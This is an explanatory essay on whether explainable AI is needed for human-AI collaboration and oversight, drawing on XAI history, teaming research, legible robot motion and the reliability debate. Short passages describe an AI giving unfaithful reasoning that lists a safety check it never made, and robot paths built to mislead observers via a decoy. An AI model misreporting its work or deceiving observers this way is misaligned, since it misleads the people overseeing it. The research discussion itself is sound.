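# Explainable AI as a precondition for human-AI collaboration

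## What an AI would have to make legible

Explainable AI is a field of research on how to give people usable information about why an AI system produced a particular output. The field exists because most current systems learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote and can point to later. A neural network, a model made of very many numerical weights that training adjusts, usually contains no such rules, and its developers often cannot tell why it gave one answer and not another. As companies, hospitals and public offices hand more work to these systems, there is a practical dispute over whether people need explanations before they can work with an AI and answer for the results, or whether something else would be enough.

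Zhang, An and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, a survey of 100 user studies, that researchers often use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency interchangeably. Here, an explanation is information given to a person about why an AI produced an output. It is legible if the person working with the AI can understand it in the time available and act on it. A log of ten thousand lines may contain every reason for a decision and still be too long for someone who has to decide by noon to understand.

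### Collaboration and oversight

*Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) defines human-AI collaboration as a "reciprocal, goal-oriented partnership". The term covers decision support, where the AI recommends and a person decides, as well as joint creative work and closer partnerships in which each side adapts to the other. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) traces the idea to a 1960 paper by the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider, who wanted people to set the goals and criteria while computers did the routine work needed to prepare for decisions.

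Full automation removes the person from the work, but people and AI can also share it to varying degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) classifies these arrangements by the user's role. An agent here is an AI system that plans and uses tools to carry out a series of actions, with little step-by-step instruction. At the lowest level of autonomy, the user is an operator who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At the next level, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over the agent's work at any time. At the three higher levels, the user is a consultant, then an approver and finally an observer. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a choice that developers make, separate from how capable the agent is.

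Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, classed 52% of conversations on its Claude.ai service in November 2025 as augmentation, meaning that the person and the model worked on the task together, and 45% as automation. The amount of back-and-forth depends heavily on the product. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026), the median conversation that produced a blog post or article in its chat and Cowork products ran to 13 rounds, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, its coding agent, contained a single human prompt. Someone who types one prompt has one chance to state the task, so misunderstandings that would have come out during those 13 rounds must be caught some other way or they stay in the article.

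Oversight differs from collaboration, though one person may do both. It is a person's ability to understand, question, stop or reverse what an AI does, and to answer for it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening to reduce the risks of using it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) places the overseer outside the normal chain of decision, so the work goes ahead without the overseer, who can step in to correct it. For example, a buyer who works through a shortlist with an agent is collaborating, while a purchasing manager who watches the orders that several agents place, and can block one, is overseeing.

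Explanation can supply only part of what an overseer needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes four requirements from earlier work: causal power over the system, epistemic access (knowing enough about what it is doing), self-control and fitting intentions. A manager who understands an order perfectly but has no authority to cancel it lacks causal power. Gaube and colleagues are careful about the part that explanation does supply, writing that transparency and explainability "may be prerequisites for effective oversight". Whether they are is disputed.

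### Task definition, information sources, decision path

For a piece of work, an AI could separately expose its task definition, its information sources and its decision path. The task definition is the AI's interpretation of the problem: the goal, the measure of success, the constraints and the assumptions. The information sources are the documents, data and learned knowledge that the answer draws on, including the choice of what to leave out. The decision path is the steps the AI took and the considerations it weighed to get from the task and the information to the output.

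Official guidance already names two of them. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, one of the intergovernmental economic organisation's AI principles, calls for plain information on "the sources of data/input, factors, processes and/or logic" behind an output, where feasible and useful. It does not cover how the system interpreted its task. That omission does little harm for a credit-scoring model, because the builders fixed the task in advance, but an agent has to work out its task from a sentence or two.

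A hypothetical example shows why the three need separating. A buyer at a bicycle maker asks an agent for the best battery supplier. The agent takes "best" to mean lowest price. It reads the websites of three suppliers, Arden, Bexley and Corran, but doesn't check a database of product recalls, where the buyer would have found that Arden withdrew a batch of overheating packs last spring. Corran's site gives no quote, so the agent drops Corran. It then recommends Arden, the cheaper of the remaining two, in a confident and well-written paragraph.

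Suppose the agent discloses only that its task is to find the lowest unit price. The buyer immediately sees that price alone is the wrong criterion and adds safety and delivery time, as Licklider's division of labour leaves the buyer to do. But the buyer still does not know that the agent never looked at recalls, or that Corran has gone. Even the correction may not work, since the agent could take its safety information from Arden's own website.

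If the agent showed only a list of its information sources, the user would see three supplier websites. An experienced buyer would notice that the list has no recall database, but a newcomer might not, because the list doesn't show what the agent skipped. It also doesn't reveal the agent's price-only goal, since an agent that considered quality might have opened the same three pages. The list is misleading about Corran, because three websites suggest three candidates when the agent compared only two.

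The decision path would show that the agent collected the quotes, excluded Corran for lack of one, and chose the lower of the other two. The buyer could then telephone Corran for a quote. A careful buyer would also guess from these steps that price was the only measure, so the disclosures overlap somewhat. The path records only the steps the agent took, so it would not show that the agent never checked the recall database, the step that matters most in this example.

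### What it is doing now, and why it did it

It also matters when the buyer learns these things. A wrong goal is easier to correct before the agent starts than after it has placed the order. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an expert committee's review of research for military and other operational settings, distinguishes two components of transparency by their timing. Display transparency gives a person a real-time understanding of what the system is doing. Researchers grade it in levels, from the system's current action up to its predictions. Explainability provides a retrospective understanding of the logic, process, factors or reasoning behind an action or recommendation.

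For the buyer, display transparency might be a status line showing that the agent is on the second of three supplier sites with nothing else in the queue. Explainability would be a note, after the recommendation, on why the agent recommended Arden over Bexley. The committee believes that people under time pressure will decide mainly on what the display shows them. Explanations help later, by improving the person's mental model of the system before the next decision. When there is time to read and think, as there is when choosing a supplier, both the display and the explanation can inform the decision.

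### The main kinds of explanation

Researchers and developers have tried many forms, and most of them expose one of the three things better than the others.

- **Feature attribution** gives each input a score for how much it pushed the output one way or the other. For an image, the result is often a heat map over the pixels. It exposes the weighing inside a single decision, for instance that price counted for far more than delivery time.
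- **Counterfactuals** describe a change that would have altered the result: had Bexley charged 4% less, the agent would have chosen Bexley. They answer the questions "why not?" and "what if?", and they give a person who wants to challenge a decision something definite to work with.
- **Similar examples** show past cases that resemble the present one. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, describes a system that explained its findings of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by showing radiologists other images selected to teach them how it classified. The radiologists became better at predicting the algorithm than at predicting the condition, which is a useful reminder that understanding a system and getting the diagnosis right are separate achievements.
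- **Written reasoning**, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model produces while working towards an answer. It can touch on the task, the sources and the path all at once, in ordinary language, which makes it the easiest form to read and perhaps the easiest to over-trust.
- **Citations** attach documents to claims. They expose information sources, at least the ones the system chose to cite.
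- **Plans** set out what an agent intends to do before it does it. At the collaborator level that Feng and colleagues describe, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits, deletes or adds steps directly. A plan is the natural place to catch a wrong task definition, and a plan of three website visits would also have given the buyer a chance to add a fourth.

### From MYCIN to the DARPA programme

People have wanted explanations from AI for about as long as practical AI has existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections using if-then rules drawn from experts. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, reproduce a session in which MYCIN prompts the doctor to enter whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program prints its current goal (finding the category of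 the organism), the facts already established, and the rule being applied. Under that rule, if the infection did not begin in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", rated 0.8, for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW shows what established a given fact. For one laboratory result, the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

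These traces left a lot out, even though they came from the rules the program ran. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey describes his attempt to teach medical students from them. One rule kept MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but the program didn't contain the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN also couldn't explain why it took up one hypothesis before another, which often depended on the order in which somebody had entered the rules. The National Academies committee adds that explanations of this type tended to become "soliloquies", giving a whole train of thought when the listener wanted one step of it.

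Later systems built on neural networks had no explicit rules to inspect. In May 2017 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, launched a four-year programme on explainable AI, and its name for the field, XAI, stuck. Gunning and Aha describe three technical strategies in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. Teams could alter deep networks so that they learned more explainable features, build models whose structure people can read, or treat a finished model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation from its behaviour. The programme assumed that the most accurate methods are often the hardest to explain. It also required teams to test their explanations on people, with questions such as when the system fails and how a user can correct an error.

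About 12,700 people took part in those tests. Turek, who later managed the programme, reports that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for the help to matter, and the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Users' preference for explanations is therefore poor evidence that the explanations work.

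### Faithfulness and reliance

An explanation or citation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, rather than merely sounding right. MYCIN's traces were faithful by construction. A language model's written reasoning is not guaranteed to be faithful, so researchers test it by comparing the stated reasons with the model's behaviour. In the supplier example, an unfaithful account might list a safety check that the agent never made, which would leave the buyer worse off than having no account at all.

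Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A buyer who orders from Arden because the AI's paragraph reads smoothly is over-relying. One who rejects every recommendation after a single bad one will soon reject a sound one. Explanations can lead to either error, and the National Academies committee cites studies in which explanations raised the risk of over-reliance even though they gave users no meaningful new information.

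Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. A team can beat the unaided person and still fall short of this standard by doing worse than the AI by itself. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models mathematically how this happens. If people combined the AI's advice with their own knowledge perfectly, they would always add something. In the model they neglect correlation, treating the advice as new evidence when it partly repeats what they already know. As a result, once the AI is capable enough, it does better alone than with their help. The buyer makes this mistake if both buyer and agent have read Arden's brochure and the buyer counts it twice. A list of the agent's information sources could in principle prevent this, provided the buyer reads it and adjusts for the overlap.

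### Three views and five questions

On the first view, people cannot work with an AI they cannot follow. The buyer has to see the task definition, the information sources and the decision path to know what to correct and to answer honestly for the purchase. A second camp holds that proven reliability is enough. If the agent's recommendations have turned out well over many comparable purchases, the buyer learns more from that record than from any account of the agent's reasoning. Others would focus on making answers easy to check. They want a recommendation to come with a dated quote, a safety certificate and a recall search that the buyer can repeat in a minute, however the agent reached the recommendation.

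These views part on questions that evidence can at least partly settle.

1. Can people see and correct the task an AI has set itself? Showing "lowest price" to the buyer helps only if the buyer notices the mistake and the agent then works to the corrected goal.
2. Do cited sources show what an answer rests on? A model can answer from what it learned in training and attach a document that happens to agree.
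3. Does the stated decision path match how the AI decided? If it often does not, the first view is asking for something that current systems cannot reliably give.
4. Do explanations make people and AI decide better together, or do they mainly make people more willing to agree?
5. Does legibility let people oversee AI agents, whose work may run to hundreds of steps before anybody looks at it?

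## The view that people cannot work with an AI they cannot follow

The argument that human-AI collaboration requires explanation begins with research on how people work with each other. Much of that research derives from Herbert Clark's work in linguistics, which engineers later extended to robots and software.

### Common ground

*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) starts with the example of a piano duet. The players have to choose the same piece and match each other's entrances, tempo and loudness as they play. Both tasks depend on common ground, which is the partners' mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions. Grounding adds to it by establishing that one partner has understood what the other meant.

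In this process, the listener also has to show that they have understood. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Although he has uttered the question, he hasn't managed to ask it until she shows that she has understood. Clark and Brennan argue that people look for positive evidence of understanding and do not just wait for complaints. This evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", steady attention, or a relevant next turn, such as an answer that fits the question.

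In the battery example, a relevant next turn is poor evidence that the agent has understood the buyer. When the buyer asks for the best supplier, the agent names one, and it would have done so whether it took "best" to mean cheapest or safest. In another of Clark and Brennan's exchanges, one person reads out a book number, "F six two", the other repeats it, and the first confirms it. An agent that restated its goal as "lowest unit price" would give the buyer the same chance to object.

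However, partners aim only for understanding "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and they try to minimize their combined effort in reaching it. This supports asking an agent to show how it interpreted the task, but it doesn't imply that the buyer needs to see everything behind the answer. The account also describes people, so applying it to machines requires further argument.

### Automation as a team player

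Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues (2004) make that argument in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*. They say participants in joint activity must agree to work together (the "Basic Compact"), be able to predict each other's actions, be able to direct each other as conditions change, and maintain common ground. The compact is usually unspoken, and it commits participants to repairing misunderstandings and giving notice before they drop out.

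Commercial pilots using the most automated flight systems sometimes could not tell what the automation was doing, why, or what it would do next. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, the automation can compensate without giving the crew any sign. The crew may not notice the problem until the system is close to the limit of what it can correct, and then they take over late or unprepared. Klein and colleagues report that this problem has played a part in several aviation accidents and incidents. The usual remedy is an alarm, but alarms with a fixed threshold tend to go off too early or too late.

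They conclude that agents must make their own "targets, states, capacities, intentions, changes, and upcoming actions" obvious to the people who work with them. They also point out that when an agent adapts to its operator, it may become harder to predict, and the operator may then be less willing to adapt to it.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, turn these ideas into three requirements that a designer can work from:

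- **Observability** means that others can see the relevant parts of a team member's status, and of its knowledge of the team, the task and the surroundings.
- **Predictability** means that others can rely on its actions when they plan their own.
- **Directability** means that others can change what it does, whether by a command, a suggestion or a well-timed warning.

All three requirements apply in both directions, so the machine must also be able to interpret signals from the person. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the requirements with an earlier field study, in which scientists worked with a robot in a desert. The scientists couldn't watch the robot carry out commands, which Johnson and colleagues class as a lack of observability. The scientists also kept wondering why the robot had made certain decisions, which Johnson and colleagues class as a problem of predicting its behaviour. On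 this reading, people ask "why?" to know what to expect, and an explanation is one way of telling them.

They ask designers to provide enough of the three to support the ways the person and the machine depend on each other. They do not ask for as much as possible, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

### Three levels of transparency

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), from the US Army Research Laboratory, proposes a more detailed list of what an operator should see. It adapts a theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean together, and predicts what will happen next. At level 1, the interface shows the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the agent considered.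 Level 3 adds predicted outcomes, with the likelihood of success and the uncertainty of the predictions.

These levels only partly match the task definition, information sources and decision path. Level 1 would show the buyer the goal of finding the lowest unit price, which is the core of the task definition. Level 2 is mostly the decision path, including the step that excluded Corran, but the constraints it shows are also part of the task definition. Level 3 matches none of the three because it concerns the future, for example that Arden will probably deliver by March but its quote may have expired.

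Information sources have no level of their own, so designers have to decide which level to put them in. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a display for a robotic mule that carries an infantry squad's supplies. At level 1, the display showed how the robot perceived its surroundings and interpreted its human teammates' actions. The National Academies committee notes that some researchers also want displays to show which raw data a system uses, so that people can recognise the system's limits and biases.

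The 2018 paper also gives a good reason for an AI to show its reasoning. Suppose an agent builds its plan around three constraints, and its operators know from an intelligence report that the third no longer matters. They can tell the agent to ignore it only if they can see that the agent is using it. People often know things the AI doesn't, but they may not realize that it needs this knowledge unless they can see some of its reasoning.

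Chen and colleagues accept that some situations do not require all three levels. An operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. More information also gives operators more to read. In several experiments, operators performed better when more of the levels were displayed, but the effect on their workload varied.

### Shared mental models and calibrated trust

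A mental model is the knowledge a person uses to describe, explain and predict some part of the world. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) explains that team members have a shared mental model when their individual models of the task and the team are similar. A nurse who shares a surgeon's model of an operation can have the next instrument ready before the surgeon asks. Research on human teams links better shared models to better performance, and explanations are an obvious way to help a person build a model of an AI. But according to the same review, it is still unclear how shared models form between people and AI, or how to measure them.

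The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* comes close to calling understanding a precondition for collaboration. In the committee's judgment, a human-AI team will not outperform people or AI working alone unless the people can understand and predict the AI's behaviour, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input, and control it in time. In an overview of research on these teams, Schmutz, Outland and colleagues report that they often underperform, and attribute this to poor team cognition and inadequate mutual understanding. This fits the committee's view but does not show that better explanations would fix the teams. The committee's phrase "understand and predict" also combines two abilities, and a person can have one without the other.

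No operator has a complete mental model of a complex system. Lee and See (2004) argue in *Trust in Automation* that when a full understanding is impractical, trust guides how much people rely on the system. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See's terms "misuse" and "disuse" correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance.

Chen and colleagues use an unmanned vehicle to illustrate three kinds of information that help calibrate an operator's trust. *Purpose* is what the vehicle is for, such as detecting threats along a route. *Process* is how its algorithm works and whether that suits the job, for instance whether it identifies threats or merely monitors an area. *Performance* is how reliable it has been, including whether it does badly on a certain terrain. Only process requires something like an explanation of how the system works. An operator can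 learn from experience alone to distrust the vehicle on that terrain, but one who also knows the cause, perhaps that tall grass blocks its sensors, can anticipate trouble in a place where nobody has driven it.

The National Academies committee uses Lee and See's model to describe three ways an explanation can affect trust. People may follow the reasoning itself (analytic trust), recognise a familiar pattern, as when a system talks "like a pilot" (analogic trust), or feel safe with the system (affective trust). The agent's confident paragraph about Arden could raise the buyer's trust in the last two ways without revealing anything about how the agent chose. Higher trust is therefore the wrong measure of success. Chen and colleagues expect a transparent display to lower trust in a system that the operator can see is unreliable.

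### Working out a goal from a movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) expresses part of this view mathematically. It calls a movement predictable when it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, which is normally the most efficient movement. A legible movement is one that quickly reveals the goal to an observer who doesn't know it. This meaning of "legible" is narrower than the one used in the rest of the discussion because it concerns only the goal.

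Consider a robot arm reaching for the right-hand one of two cups that stand close together. Before it moves, an observer gives each cup a probability of 0.5. After seeing the start of the movement, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

P(right | movement) = P(movement | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(movement | right) × P(right) + P(movement | left) × P(left)]

Suppose the arm heads almost straight for the cup. An efficient arm would often start that way for either cup, so let the probability of this opening be 0.50 if the goal is the right cup and 0.40 if it is the left. The probability of the right cup then rises from 0.50 to only 0.25 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.56, so the observer has learned almost nothing. If the arm instead swings out to the right first, the movement is unusual for the right cup, with a probability of 0.20, but even more unusual for the left, with a probability of 0.05. The probability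 of the right cup becomes 0.10 ÷ 0.125, or 0.80. The curve is less predictable than the straight line (0.20 against 0.50) but more legible. Dragan and colleagues found in experiments that predictability and legibility can conflict.

To score a whole movement, researchers average the probability of the true goal over time and give early moments more weight. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) restates the formula, which, with invented figures for three moments, works like this:

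| Moment | Weight | Straight movement | Curved movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Middle | 2 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Late | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Weighted average | | 0.67 | 0.86 |

The observer identifies the cup in the end either way. The curve gives more time to step in if it is the wrong one.

Exaggerating a robot's motion helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested movements on novice observers and found that legibility rose as long as the motion stayed within certain bounds. Beyond those bounds, the motion became confusing, and the observers' confidence that they knew the robot's intent fell significantly.

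More recently, *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) applies the idea to a robot that has to infer a user's goal from the user's inputs. The robot favours actions that make its inference visible. The method divides the likelihood of an action under the inferred goal by its likelihood under the most easily confused alternative. For the two cups, this ratio is 4 for the curved opening and 1.25 for the straight one. A ratio below 1 would mean that the action suggests some other goal. The user can thus see from the robot's motion that it has misread the task, without needing a written explanation.

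*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) extends legibility from movements to plans, where an observer with an imperfect view tries to narrow down the possible goals. The supplier agent could make its plans legible too. The buyer learns little from seeing it open a price page, because that step fits almost any purchasing goal. Opening the recall database first would suggest that safety matters, and would take the agent almost no extra effort.

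But legibility doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because an observer can draw the natural inference and still be wrong. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) uses the same mathematics to generate paths that head for a decoy before curving towards the real goal. If the arm swung left before taking the right-hand cup, the observer would judge the left-hand cup more likely, because the observer assumes that the movement isn't meant to mislead.

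### Strictly necessary, or a help

Taken literally, the claim that people *cannot* work with an AI they cannot follow is stronger than most of this research supports. Johnson and colleagues' distinction between "hard" and "soft" dependencies can make it more precise. A dependency is hard if the joint work can't go ahead unless it is met, and soft if meeting it only offers a chance to do the work better. For example, a blind person who needs a guide dog to navigate has a hard dependency, while a colleague who mentions that it has started to rain is meeting a soft one.

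An explanation would be strictly necessary only if it met a hard dependency that nothing else could meet. The supplier agent has a hard dependency on the buyer, because it can't know how much the company cares about safety until somebody tells it. But the buyer could have put that in the request. The buyer needs to see the agent's goal when they can't foresee which part of the request the agent will misread, which must be common when the request is only a sentence or two.

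Even then, one question may be enough. Johnson and colleagues describe an earlier system by the roboticist Terrence Fong in which a robot that was unsure of its surroundings would ask a person "Are these rocks?" or "Can I drive through?" If no answer came in time, the robot decided for itself. The person could help without seeing the robot's whole plan. But this relied on the robot detecting its own uncertainty, so it would not have helped with the agent that took "best" to mean cheapest, which had no uncertainty to detect.

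Hauptman, Schelble and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the influence of AI autonomy on AI explainability levels*, give some evidence against the literal claim. Their participants set up simulated computer networks with an AI teammate, connecting the cables while the AI configured the devices. Each participant worked once with an AI that explained a lot and once with one that explained little, and participants rated the one that explained less as more trustworthy and more competent. These are ratings, however, and people can trust the wrong system. The division of labour also matters, because someone connecting cables has little need to know why the AI chose a particular setting. In follow-up design sessions, twelve of the participants wanted different things explained depending on what the team needed to know.

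### Must it explain, or must it be predictable?

Klein and colleagues list four requirements, which include predictability but not explanation. They observe that people readily hand tasks to simple machines whose design makes their behaviour plain. Search-and-rescue dogs are harder to reconcile with the view. The National Academies committee counts them, along with drones, as members of disaster-response teams, and stresses that a dog need not search as a human would. A dog can't give its reasons, so its handler relies on training and on knowing how that dog behaves.

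The committee uses the example of animals to answer the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who objects to calling an AI a teammate. Shneiderman fears that the word will mislead people about what they are getting, and prefers terms such as "supertools", which imply that the person is in charge. If he is right, much of the argument from human teamwork weakens, because people don't need common ground with a tool. The committee replies that an AI can take on interdependent roles that a helmet or a map cannot, and that calling it a teammate doesn't give it a human's authority or responsibility. The buyer's problem remains whichever word is used, because an agent that interprets a request may get it wrong.

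Predictability can replace explanation when the task is narrow and the conditions resemble those in which people learned what to expect. A system that keeps learning is harder to predict because the user's mental model goes out of date, and the National Academies committee expects transparency and explanation to matter more for that reason. Advisers pose a further difficulty, because a buyer who could predict every recommendation would not need the agent. The buyer needs to predict when the agent will go wrong, and for an unfamiliar purchase, knowing the agent's goal and what it has left out helps a great deal.

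### Colleagues whose minds are closed

A common-sense objection is that people already work with colleagues whose thinking they can't observe. A manager can't inspect an experienced buyer's brain, and the buyer's own account of a decision may be mistaken or tidied up afterwards. If this doesn't prevent collaboration between people, it seems unfair to demand more of a machine.

Defenders of explanation reply that colleagues share a background that partly replaces explanation. Klein and colleagues note that people can often work out how a teammate is thinking by consulting their own thought processes, but that this usually fails with machines. A manager can assume without asking that a human buyer would worry about batteries catching fire. The manager would have been wrong to assume the same of the agent, and would have found no reason in its fluent answer to doubt that assumption.

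Accountability explains more of why people might need to follow an AI's reasoning when they don't need to follow a colleague's. A human buyer who ignores a recall can lose a bonus or a job, and so has a motive to check even when nobody is watching. The National Academies committee treats people as legally and morally responsible for their actions and gives this as one reason to keep them in charge of human-AI teams. If an AI agent overlooks the recall, the person who approved the order has to answer for it, and legal duties to explain partly reflect this. That person has a stronger claim to see the reasons for the choice than someone who can refer the question to a colleague.

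The reply works best for open-ended tasks. Klein and colleagues themselves observe that bureaucracies with high staff turnover use explicit procedures to make up for a lack of shared experience. A company could do the same with its agent by requiring a recall search before every recommendation and blocking any order that lacks one. The manager would not need to follow the agent's reasoning to know that the search had taken place. But such a rule protects only against the omissions its writers anticipated.

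## The view that proven reliability is enough

A track record includes mistakes of every kind, even those nobody thought to write a rule against, while a rule that requires a recall search catches only one kind. On this view, a buyer, doctor or forecaster can therefore work well with a system that nobody can explain, as long as people have tested it thoroughly on the job it will do.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

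The philosopher Alex London argued for this view in 2019 with examples from medicine, where evidence that a drug helps has been enough for doctors to prescribe it. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) disagrees with London's argument but treats it as one of the main cases against requiring explanations.

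London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations on the theory that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually disproved the theory. A hospital would likewise be putting theory above results if it chose a less accurate diagnostic system because its doctors could follow the reasoning, and some patients' diseases would go undiagnosed.

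London would have regulators approve each system only for the tasks on which it has been validated, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions. Developers would look for the conditions under which the system becomes inaccurate, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep auditing it afterwards. Peters (2024) similarly argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that irrelevant features can unconsciously influence how scientists classify things, yet other scientists can still have good grounds to trust them.

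Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, question the comparison between AI and drugs. Only specialists may operate radiography machines, because safe use requires some knowledge of how the machines work and fail. A diagnostic AI may be more like a radiography machine than a drug. Cinà and colleagues also point out that a hospital can ask for both testing and explanation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from the ones doctors see in practice. A developer who sees that a model's reasoning is medically implausible can discard the model before anyone pays for a trial.

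### Which decisions need reasons

In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, Robbins (2019) objects to any general principle that AI must be able to give reasons for its decisions. Robbins thinks the need for reasons depends on the decision, whoever makes it. A parent asks a child to explain hitting a sibling, but doesn't demand a justification when the child suddenly starts dancing. Similarly, when a bank's software blocks a card over a suspicious payment, the customer can confirm the payment, so only the software's accuracy matters.

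Robbins also describes a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was 93% accurate, compared with 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average. If it misses a case, the caller is no worse off than without it, though Robbins admits that operators might stop listening for the signs themselves.

Robbins sees a catch-22 in decisions that do need reasons, such as refusing a loan. A bank employee can check an AI's reasons only by knowing which reasons are acceptable, but a bank that knows this could write them into an ordinary program and would not need machine learning. This argument overlooks that people often recognise a bad reason they would never have thought to rule out. The buyer in the battery example might not write a rule against dropping suppliers that publish no quote, but would object on seeing that the agent had dropped Corran for that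 reason. Robbins also only partly supports the reliability view, since he would keep opaque systems, however accurate, out of any decision that requires an explanation.

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) argues that explanations serve purposes that people can often achieve in other ways. Buijsman describes three of them. A system's reliability can give people grounds for believing its output. People can detect discrimination by comparing outcomes across groups, without looking inside the model. When a person and an AI disagree, Krishnan thinks it is enough to know which features the AI considered. Buijsman doubts this last claim because, in experiments, showing people the most important features has done little to improve their decisions. That result also counts against this popular form of explanation.

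### What counts as reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that people are justified in believing a system's results if the process behind them produces trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, hospital staff may trust a chemotherapy dose because the program that calculated it is reliable, even if they can't follow the calculation. In simplified form, the theory compares two probabilities:

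P(next results are trustworthy | the process is reliable) > P(next results are trustworthy | earlier successes were luck)

A run of good results is therefore not enough, because someone also has to show that it wasn't luck. Durán and Jongsma take four kinds of evidence from earlier work:

- **Verification and validation** compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
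- **Robustness analysis** tests whether a result reflects something real or comes from a flaw in the model.
- **A history of use** includes the failures as well as the successes.
- **Expert knowledge** can rule out a system that passes the other checks. Buijsman gives the example of a program that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might score well on a technical test, but experts know that facial structure is not a reliable sign of criminality.

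Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations solve the problem of opacity. The heat map or decision tree meant to explain a program usually comes from a second program, and the user then needs a reason to believe that the second program represents the first correctly. Yet they also call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that the theory does not require it.

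They also separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the program, and its reliability can't settle which of them is right. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of this convincing but still see the gap between justified belief and justified action as a reason for concern.

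### False comfort from explanations

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of single medical predictions give false comfort, and that hospitals should rely on thorough validation instead. Ghassemi's group accepts, according to Cinà and colleagues, that explanation techniques can help people study a system's general behaviour. But for a single patient, doctors often can't tell whether the explanation makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney on a scan, the doctor sees a kidney and assumes the program recognised one too, when it may have responded to something else in the same pixels.

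Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding". Heat maps can also highlight the wrong place. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays, although some clinics were already using them for quality assurance.

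Cinà and colleagues reply that this objection applies mainly to images, where a single pixel means nothing. Entries in a health record are meaningful, so if an explanation shows that a prediction depended on a patient's blood glucose and body mass index, a doctor can judge whether that is sensible. The doctor might also notice that the system has treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless. Only trials can show whether doctors then make better decisions.

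### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasters already rely on an AI model largely because of its record. The US National Hurricane Center began using Google DeepMind's model in its official forecasts in 2025 (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). WPLG Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls the 2025 season a "coming-of-age story" for AI weather models. In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head for southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted landfall in the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin.

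Forecasters can compare the model's predictions with what every storm actually did, which is better evidence of reliability than one correct forecast. Brian McNoldy, a University of Miami hurricane researcher cited by Meszaros, said that by the end of the 2025 season the model was already one of the best at predicting a storm's path and strength. Michael Lowry, a meteorologist who has advised the National Hurricane Center, calls it the best-performing computer model forecasters have ever seen. People still make the final decisions, according to the headline of eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

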